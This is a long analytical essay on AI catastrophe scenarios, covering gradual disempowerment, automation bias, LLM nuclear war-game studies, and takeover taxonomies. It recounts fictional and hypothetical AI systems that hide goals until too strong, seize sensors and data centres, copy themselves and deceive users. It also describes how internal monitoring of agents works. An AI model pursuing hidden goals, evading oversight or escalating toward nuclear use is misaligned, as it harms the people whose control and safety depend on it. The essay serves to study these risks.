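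Carl Shulman added a political objection. A handful of governments control most of the world's economy and nearly all its weapons, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers are honest, they will warn these governments that everybody, including the leaders, is going to die. The governments are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they can accept some loss of growth. Shulman concluded that advisers who merely tried to help their users, without lying to them or murdering them, would remove most of the risk.

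Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would lose control over technology this century by competing with each other, and that humanity would die out as a result. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at around 3%. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic, and saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and then go extinct.

Christiano's objection to the story seems right. The last chapters require machines that let their owners starve, and it's hard to call such machines obedient. But on the earlier chapters, he conceded that many customers will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that keeps the board content and passes the best audits people can follow, so commercial incentives may not make companies buy anything safer. Critch expected much the same. They differed mainly over whether one more talented researcher should work on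 making AI systems trustworthy or on helping the organisations that use them reach agreements.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even AI systems that do what their users ask could leave humanity powerless. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well.

People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because the systems don't work without them. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century.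 A company that wants to make money has had to offer people either something to buy or a job.

States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. These limits weaken if AI can do the work, enforce a ruler's orders and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it is a piece of culture that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

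The argument is difficult to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on its people. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even become richer, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and most economic activity is no longer related to what people want. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure food or basic freedoms. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in either case.

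### A country that lives on AI profits

The tax system shows how one of these changes can lead to the next. A country might collect $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from company profits. If the government spends an extra $5 billion on schools and clinics, workers become healthier and better educated, and they earn more. Tax from wages and spending then grows by a tenth, which brings the treasury another $8 billion.

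Some years later, AI does most of the work. The country still collects $100 billion in taxes, but $90 billion now comes from the profits of AI companies and only $10 billion from people. Spending the same $5 billion on schools and clinics now brings back $1 billion. If the government instead spends it on power stations for data centres, and this raises the companies' profits by a tenth, it gets back $9 billion. A finance minister who cares about children can still fund the schools, but the government will then collect $8 billion less each year than if it had built the power stations.

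Meanwhile, the government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages. This is the obvious and humane remedy, but it lets the government hurt citizens by stopping their payments, when they can no longer hurt it by striking or refusing to pay tax. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power depend entirely on the state to treat them well.

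The AI companies, by contrast, can hurt the government by moving abroad, so ministers give them cheaper electricity and looser rules. As the companies automate more of the remaining jobs, the $10 billion that comes from people shrinks to $5 billion, and the next finance minister has even less reason to build a school. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government has less to fear from protests, and there are no human officers to refuse an order to break one up.

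Countries that live on oil give some idea of what might happen. Political scientists call them rentier states, and find that governments with little need to tax their citizens can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing the oil money with them, while ordinary people take less part in politics. Norway is an exception. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway has never faced the full problem, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

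### A disaster without an intent to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts stories of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended it. The five categories are, in order, unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. They cover every possible case, and a story that fits more than one goes into the earliest on the list.

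The Production Web fits the unintentional category. Critch and the University of Toronto mathematician Tsimerman illustrate that category with a similar story. By 2026 language models handle most business correspondence, and customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons and soon outnumber people as producers, customers and voters. Landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.

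This version deals with politics more thoroughly than the 2021 story, in which governments simply can't keep up with the companies. Here people lose elections fairly, because they have given the vote to machines, which outnumber them and don't need food. Critch and Tsimerman call the omnicide unintentional. That label is slightly awkward because machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", but it is still defensible because most of the deaths come from hunger and pollution, which nobody meant as weapons.

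The taxonomy covers only endings in which people are killed, so it leaves out the milder endings in *Gradual Disempowerment*, such as one where people live comfortably forever in a world they can't influence.

### How much have companies handed over?

The early chapters of The Production Web make claims about how businesses behave, and by late 2026 there was some evidence to compare those claims with. Most of it comes from AI companies, which have unusually good access to the technology and also sell it.

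Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the company didn't define a contribution or disclose how much of the code went into use without human changes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude had been worth more at customer prices than the company's monthly payroll excluding shares.

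Anthropic has been hiring, whereas in Critch's story the staff would be leaving by now. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold over roughly the same period, so revenue per employee rose about 15-fold. A company can need far fewer people per dollar of revenue and still employ more of them every year, at least while it is growing this fast.

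Writing code is also a narrower task than deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader estimate, based on records of employees' work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy, which would include choosing the problem and putting the solution into use.

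The supervision also relies heavily on software. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. No team could read that many transcripts, so this may well be the best use of people's time. But people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software selects which one.

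Google DeepMind has delegated less, or at least describes its delegation more cautiously. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), did not find that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input, and a person reviewed every change before release. The share of changes that agents completed on their own rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Two measurements are too few to show how that growth will continue, but the share would reach half in 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage.

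People at DeepMind still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong. In the story, managers have given up the equivalent jobs by the second paragraph.

An experiment in running a whole business went much worse. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but it sold metal cubes at a loss, let people talk it into discounts, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That model is far out of date, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what current models could do. But they do show that a system can write good code and still run a shop badly, so companies will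 probably hand over different jobs at very different times.

The competitive pressure in the story is easier to recognise. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, said it didn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, also promised to keep humans overseeing the process. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless Claude helps to build its successors, and that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. The directors in Critch's story are under the same pressure when they cancel their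 meetings with the automated chief executive.

Competition also makes companies harder for outsiders to understand, even when they cooperate. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Critch's regulators lose track of the web because its companies stop using banks, whereas here an ordinary trade secret was enough to keep the evidence from the public. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

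### Could people live off their shares?

The most natural objection is that people don't need to be useful to be comfortable. Retired people in rich countries no longer work, and younger people are better at most jobs, but nobody expects the retired to starve soon. They own houses, shares and pensions, the law protects their property, and they vote. If AI makes companies enormously productive, everyone who owns part of a company could live like a wealthy pensioner. Christiano's arithmetic supports this, since even a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can be worth a fortune.

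Many people own no shares, however, and would need somebody to give them some. Suppose a hectare of wheat earns its owner $1,000 a year, and the same hectare covered with solar panels for a data centre earns $5,000. The price of bread will rise until growing wheat pays as well as the panels. Shareholders in the data centre can afford that bread, but a former lorry driver with no savings can't. A government could solve this fairly easily by taxing the data centre or giving every citizen a stake in it, as long as the owners can't stop the government from doing so.

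The deeper reply is that ownership depends on other people respecting a claim, and it lasts only while someone can enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who observes that England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights against machines.

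The aristocracy example supports only part of this argument. Landowners lost much of their political influence, but few went hungry and some of their descendants are still rich, which resembles relative disempowerment much more than extinction. They also lost power to other people, who had their own reasons for wanting courts that protected property.

Retired people have a similar protection because the judges, police officers and bank clerks who uphold their claims have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Any large group that tried to confiscate pensions would have to win over people who hope to receive one. If software takes over the courts, the police and the banks, nobody upholding those claims will have that personal interest.

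The software might still enforce the law perfectly, and perhaps more fairly than people do. Governments can also still act against AI companies for now, as the United States did in June when it made Anthropic suspend access to two models. But once AI does the enforcing, shares, laws and votes can't replace well-aligned AI as a safeguard, because people will have to rely on AI to uphold their rights, including a shareholder's right to an unpaid dividend.

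## Slopworld and Artificial Escalation, tools trusted more than they deserve

In "Slopworld 2035" (2025), a story by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, AI destroys civilisation even though it is worse at most jobs than the people it replaces. People put it in charge of work it can't do, and by the time they need workers who can do it, they have fired nearly all of them. The AI has no misaligned goal.

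The story begins when a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. Thom Bradley, a property developer who hates modern architecture, uses it to design an art deco apartment block with ornate steps up to the atrium. The chatbot is friendly, never disagrees with him and shows him an almost photographic model of the building. Then the builders discover that the basement is in the wrong place for the pipes and that there is no boiler room. The windows let in the summer heat, mould grows on the walls, and nobody in a wheelchair can get up the steps.

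The chatbot only turned Thom's requests into a long form, and ordinary software squeezed ready-made rooms together to match. When customers became frustrated, poorly paid workers in India secretly took over from the chatbot. An architect would have told Thom that some of his ideas were bad, but the only one left at Vastum spends the day finding cheaper materials. The government doesn't object either, because almost the only building rule it has kept is that a building mustn't fall down. Thom still makes a bigger profit than he would have with a real architect. Vastum loses money on the job, but investors cover the loss because they expect the AI to improve. Only the tenants suffer, and they can't move elsewhere because of a housing shortage.

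The same thing happens in medicine, teaching, town planning and science. Experts who complain are told they are only protecting their jobs. As their numbers shrink, fewer people can correct the machines, and the machines have fewer good examples to learn from. Planes crash after 90% of air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and Vastum blames the blackouts and shortages on Chinese saboteurs. A true believer from Vastum takes charge of reforming the American military and, on a chatbot's advice, adds AI to the nuclear warning system. Before the system is connected to the launch system, the chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether this is a good idea and receives detailed assurances that nothing can go wrong. A few months later, the system mistakes a mass of escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a war that destroys modern civilization.

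### The news behind the story

Most of these elements have real precedents. Lawyers had filed court documents containing material that ChatGPT made up. An American charity for people with eating disorders announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, and the chatbot advised people to lose weight. Amazon's "just walk out" shops, which the company presented as fully automated, relied on workers in India to review 70% of purchases. A translator titotal knows gets "proofreading" jobs repairing bad machine translations, which takes nearly as long as translating from scratch and pays less. titotal also asked one of Google's best models about two pictures of elephants without uploading any, and it compared them in depth.

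These cases show that companies sometimes sell automation that doesn't work and that customers sometimes believe them. They don't show how common this is, and titotal warns readers not to treat a few news articles as proof of a large problem. His evidence for lost skills is also weaker than the plot requires. In one study he cites, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who find such thinking difficult use AI more.

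He considers his own story very unlikely. The public already dislikes AI companies, and he expects a backlash would bring new rules long before anyone automated the nuclear arsenal. The plot therefore needs a few very rich people to gain enough power to ignore everyone else. He wrote it anyway because he finds the usual stories of AI doom even less likely. He doesn't believe that AI can rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, whereas Slopworld only needs a machine that can fool people. The machine can even be perfectly well-meaning, which might make people less careful. The danger remains even as the machine improves, as long as people's expectations rise faster than its abilities.

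One premise of Slopworld has aged badly. When titotal wrote the story, language models were doing poorly on olympiad mathematics, and he thought it wrong to expect AI to prove unsolved theorems within three years. Claude took the leading part in proving the Riemann hypothesis the following year. To be plausible now, the story would need an AI that is brilliant at some jobs and unreliable at others. People may find it easier to trust such an AI too much than one that is mediocre at everything.

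### Ninety-three minutes

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* is a 2023 short film about military commanders who use such a machine in a crisis. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, also published a written backstory with a detailed timeline.

In the Future of Life Institute's timeline, the American military buys TLDR, an AI system that analyses incoming information and suggests responses. Its makers train it in simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts and comes much faster. From 2030 it gives sound advice in several tense incidents near Taiwan. China builds a very similar system.

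At 2:18 a.m. Colorado time one day in October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwanese commanders pick an option from TLDR's list and shoot it down. Chinese commanders, who couldn't get a warning through in time, see this as an overreaction. They respond with a limited test of an AI cyberattack system, but Taiwan's network connects to the American one, and the attack reaches the systems that control American nuclear weapons.

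TLDR urgently requests a higher alert, and an operator agrees. The next four moves take 22 seconds:

1. A Chinese monitoring system detects the American alert and raises its own.
2. TLDR readies American missile defences, which it may do without asking anybody.
3. Chinese experts have taught their system that this would be one of the first steps in an American attack, so it starts to protect and relocate China's missiles. American plans in fact leave the step until late, to avoid alarming China.
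4. An American system detects the missiles' preparations.

People then approve almost everything the machines suggest. American commanders accept a recommendation to go to the second-highest alert level as if it were an order. Chinese commanders agree to move underwater drones closer to American submarines. One drone gets too close, destroys itself to avoid capture, and sinks a submarine without China's leaders finding out.

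Twenty-five minutes have passed since the first drone went astray. After a furious debate, the American president approves a cyberattack on some of China's nuclear missiles as a measured response. Taiwan fires conventional missiles that China fears may be nuclear, and at 3:51 China launches its own. Several hundred million people die in the first week. In the backstory, nearly 8 billion more starve, but the institute's page about the film estimates that a nuclear winter could kill two in three people on Earth.

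AI greatly speeds up this crisis, but people make the worst decisions, and they have many minutes to make some of them. Before the crisis, China had adopted a policy of launching as soon as it detected an attack, the United States had refused inspections of the missiles it gave Taiwan, and the two militaries had no reliable way to talk. A crisis under these conditions could turn into a nuclear war without any AI. The plot also relies on several pieces of bad luck, including two drones that go astray, though the 22 seconds in the middle don't depend on any.

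### Escalation without a malfunction

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.27 times the rival's price, probably because the seller didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each program followed a sensible rule exactly, but together they raised the price by about 27% with each round of adjustments, and it reached $23.7 million before anybody corrected it.

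Military alerts can behave in the same way. Suppose one country's system answers any rise in the other's alert level with a rise *a* times as large, and the other's system answers with one *b* times as large. After one exchange, an initial rise of size 1 has become *a* × *b*. The rises grow with every exchange if this product is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

Neither country can discover the product by examining only its own system. If one responds with 0.8 times what it detects and the other with 1.5 times, the product is 1.2, and ten exchanges magnify a small disturbance about sixfold. The engineers who chose 0.8 could truthfully say that their system always responds with less than it detects. Testing it against a scripted opponent won't reveal the problem either, because a script doesn't react. Alerts can't rise forever as prices can, but they can lead to an attack if they rise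 until waiting seems more dangerous than firing.

Speed then determines whether people can interrupt the escalation. At the film's pace of about seven seconds a move, ten exchanges, or 20 moves, take less than two and a half minutes. If officials spent an hour on each move, the exchanges would take 20 hours, and officials would have time to make a telephone call.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea from safety engineering to AI. A system can become dangerous even when every component does exactly what its designers intended, and traditional checks for components that might break can miss this danger. The method therefore examines how the components, including the people, control one another.

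The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), an article that accompanied the film, compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe an enormous sum off the value of American shares in less than an hour. An exchange automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Buyers and sellers had to obey the exchange, but no institution can impose a pause on two nuclear powers.

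### Good scores and unreliable answers

Slopworld's warning system and TLDR both have excellent records until they fail. Real models can also be unreliable despite excellent average scores. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google asked models questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get about the same share of questions right five times in a row.

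Tests of longer tasks show the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated a set of tasks several times and completed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares two OpenAI models whose first-run scores were statistically hard to tell apart. On repeated runs, one model solved all 25 problems in a set every time, while the other solved only 16 of them every time. A customer who tried each model once could easily have missed the difference.

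Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model does a real job. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, so this case is much less extreme than Vastum's chatbot. But a company that replaced its researchers because of a model's index score would be making the kind of mistake titotal describes.

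Even very thorough testing leaves a lot of risk when a single error could start a war. Slopworld's warning system performs well in more than a million hours of simulation, or about 114 years. If the system raised no false alarms in that time, its makers could be 95% confident only that it would average fewer than three per million hours, or one every 38 years. Even that estimate assumes that the simulation resembles the real world. If the simulation contains no escaped balloons, a perfect result doesn't show how the system will respond to real ones.

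### When the machine is wrong and the evidence is visible

People could still catch these errors if they trusted their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experts do this. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans using suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

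| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could see every scan themselves, and many would presumably have rated them correctly without help. Experience protected them somewhat, which supports the part of Slopworld where errors multiply as the experts leave. Yet even the experienced radiologists usually got the scan wrong when the AI did. The experiment was small, no patient's health depended on the answers, and a real product with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than anything in the film or in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article, which argues that officers under stress would defer to AI but doesn't measure whether they do.

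In the most famous nuclear false alarm, by contrast, the officer on duty did not trust the computer. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

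Petrov overruled a machine, but one case can't show how many officers would. He also knew that the Soviet system was new and had faults, which gave him a reason for doubt that the film's commanders lack. TLDR had given them good advice for two years, so, like Friendlyface's customers, they have learned from experience that the advice works.

### Language models play war games

The danger of deference also depends on the advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a simulated crisis, with a single model playing all eight countries in each game. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All the models escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

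Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reduced this behaviour with two simple changes. They repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. But they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. A government could also give a model less peaceful instructions.

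*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer crises between stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

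| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

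The result closest to the film is that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive under time pressure. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and in a typical game it went beyond threatening strategic strikes. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

There are good reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts. Each model played a side only 14 times, so 7% is one game. The instructions gave one leader a risk-tolerant character, and every game had a winner and a loser, which may have made backing down look like failure.

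A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found much more restraint. It asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by experts in international relations. The study asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

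Part of the gap between the two studies arises because each game gave a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, over about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using one each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table, so the different roles and options probably also matter, as does playing against an opponent that escalates. A model that gives moderate answers to separate questions may therefore behave differently in a long crisis.

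The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same decision in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

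The nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and a multiple-choice question leaves out much of what an adviser would say. When models could reject all the options in some arms-control questions, most did so and proposed conditional cooperation. Neither this study nor Payne's gave a model's advice to a real officer, so they can't show whether anyone would follow it. Both studies also tested models that were several versions out of date by December 2026.

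### Would better AI help?

Whether a more accurate AI system makes its users safer depends on whether accuracy or trust rises faster. Suppose a system gives bad advice 5% of the time, and its users check it carefully and catch nine errors out of ten. They then act on bad advice in 0.5% of cases. A new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but its users relax and catch just one error in five. They now act on bad advice in 0.8% of cases, even though the system makes a fifth as many errors. If a later version is wrong only 0.1% of the time, they are safer than they were at the start even if they never check it.

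Better AI could therefore be more dangerous for a while and safer in the end if people keep using it for the same decisions, but they probably won't. If they use the last version for ten times as many decisions, they will act on twice as much bad advice as they did at first, and some of those decisions will be more important.

Progress in AI clearly makes Slopworld less plausible. A model that can really do an architect's job won't leave out the boiler room, and Thom's tenants won't care that no human drew the plans. The story then has to rely on jobs that AI still does badly without anyone noticing.

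More reliable tools would help less in Artificial Escalation, because the two systems would keep exchanging alerts even if both detected everything correctly. A better TLDR could help by recognising that the situation was new to it and asking for guidance, as the backstory says it should have done. But a more reliable system isn't necessarily more restrained. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of military command and control, makes a more modest recommendation, that people keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without it when it fails.

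### Who decides on a launch

No nuclear-armed state is known to have given AI the authority to launch. Seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly endorsed that principle in November 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that human control doesn't depend only on these commitments, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision and leaders have no reason to hand it to a machine.

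This is a strong objection to the end of Slopworld, where a machine starts the war by itself. It hardly affects Artificial Escalation, in which human leaders make the final decisions. Those leaders lack an accurate picture of what has happened, and AI already helps to produce the picture that real leaders would rely on. Existing American early-warning systems are partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says that AI could improve how such systems process and verify information. Using AI this way could prevent a false alarm like Petrov's, but it could also cause one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries have begun to integrate AI without the safety frameworks they need to manage the consequences.

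Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, at least in principle. In his account of their meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they want humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Human involvement alone may not be enough, because the operator who accepts TLDR's advice without question is involved in the decision too.

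Wider commitments have been harder to get. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the nuclear-armed states considered the resolution's language too vague, so none of them supported it.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more practical proposals, published in September 2026 by an American and a Chinese scholar. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means and to set up a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Sisson's rule alone would not have been enough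 in the film's backstory, where people approved the cyberattack and the AI then spread into the nuclear network on its own. A hotline might have helped more, because commanders on both sides spend part of the 93 minutes trying and failing to reach each other.

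## The steps the stories share and where they part

The six catastrophe scripts involve different products and endings, but in each one people hand something over to a machine and later can't undo the result.

| Story | Product | What people hand over | Why they trust it | Does the AI have its own goal? | Visible warning | Step nobody can undo | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turry | Handwriting machine | An hour of internet access | It seems far less intelligent than people, who can unplug it | Yes, writing cards | It finds faster ways to improve itself | It copies itself to other computers | Poison kills everyone |
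| Christiano's economy | Systems that run factories, investments and defence | Design, auditing and security | The measured results are good | Yes, scoring well on the measures | Early frauds | Machines seize the sensors and data centres | People are dead or powerless while reports look perfect |
| Friendlyface | Personal adviser | Messages, then most decisions, including its maker's | Its advice always works out | Yes, but nobody learns what it is | Mild signs of deception | It controls devices and bank accounts and removes opponents | People lose control, and the authors expect extinction |
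| The Production Web | Management assistant | Management, then whole companies | Profits rise and goods get cheaper | Yes, roughly production | Auditors and regulators can't follow the companies | Well-defended factories supply everyone's basic needs | Machines use up what people need to live |
| Slopworld | Chatbots that replace professionals | Skilled jobs, then nuclear warning | They sound competent, and the seller promises more | No | Bad buildings, plane crashes, blackouts | A launch on a false alarm | Nuclear war destroys modern civilisation |
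| Artificial Escalation | Military adviser | Analysis, advice and some alerts | Two years of good advice | No | Both sides' alerts rise within seconds | Missile launches | Nuclear war and famine |

### The common sequence

Friendlyface has the clearest version of a sequence that runs through most of the stories:

1. The product brings a real benefit.
2. Its good record earns people's trust.
3. They delegate more to it.
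4. They lose the ability to check its work.
5. A shock arrives, or the system becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it.

In Christiano's economy, people lose the ability to check machines before they have delegated much to them. Engineers soon can't judge a new robot, and companies then automate most of the economy because the results are good. This order is more worrying because people who still understand a machine can refuse to give it the next job, and here they have lost that chance before most of the jobs are handed over.

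Slopworld needs less of a benefit than the first step suggests, because the chatbot's buildings only have to benefit the developer who buys the designs. People trust the chatbot because of the seller's promises rather than a good record.

The officers in Artificial Escalation still know how to analyse an alert, but they don't have time. With a few more hours, they could have checked everything.

Turry's story leaves out most of the sequence. Robotica is still developing its product when the machine kills everyone, and the engineers haven't delegated any important decisions to it. They trust it because they think it is weak. The same plot would work with a machine that had no commercial use.

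The similarity between the stories is weaker evidence than it looks. Christiano debated "The Production Web" with Critch at length, and "A Friendly Face" was revised after a comment from an organiser of the vignettes workshop. Anyone writing about an accident with a useful product will also start with the product being useful. Forster's "The Machine Stops" followed much the same steps in 1909, so the pattern may owe as much to how people tell stories as to how technology fails.

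### One system or many, sudden or slow

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven scenarios by three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI's abilities suddenly jump far beyond the earlier trend. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is which unwanted goals the systems pursue, and whether training rewarded those goals or they arose by accident.

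Turry, a single system, takes over suddenly, while the many systems in Christiano's economy take over slowly. Critch's main version of The Production Web is also slow, but his fastest version has a sudden jump. Friendlyface is a single system like Turry, but it needs about a year to gain control.

The third variable, how much of what people care about is covered by the measures used in training, also affects how much warning people get. In Christiano's economy, the machines must keep customers satisfied, cities safe and audits clean, so most visible harm would lower their scores. Critch's companies only need to produce. They have less reason to avoid visible harm, so they should start causing it earlier and give people more warnings. As Clarke and Martin point out, competition must then be fiercer to explain why people carry on regardless. The Production Web meets this condition, because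 fierce competition is its main subject.

The measures also affect the ending. They are richest in Christiano's 2019 post, and for that story Clarke and Martin guess there is perhaps an even chance that the machines leave some people alone, though mostly powerless. If the machines pursue only production, Clarke and Martin consider extinction the only likely outcome.

Hidden goals are an important exception. If the machines behave well until they are too strong to punish, people will get few warnings even in a world like Critch's.

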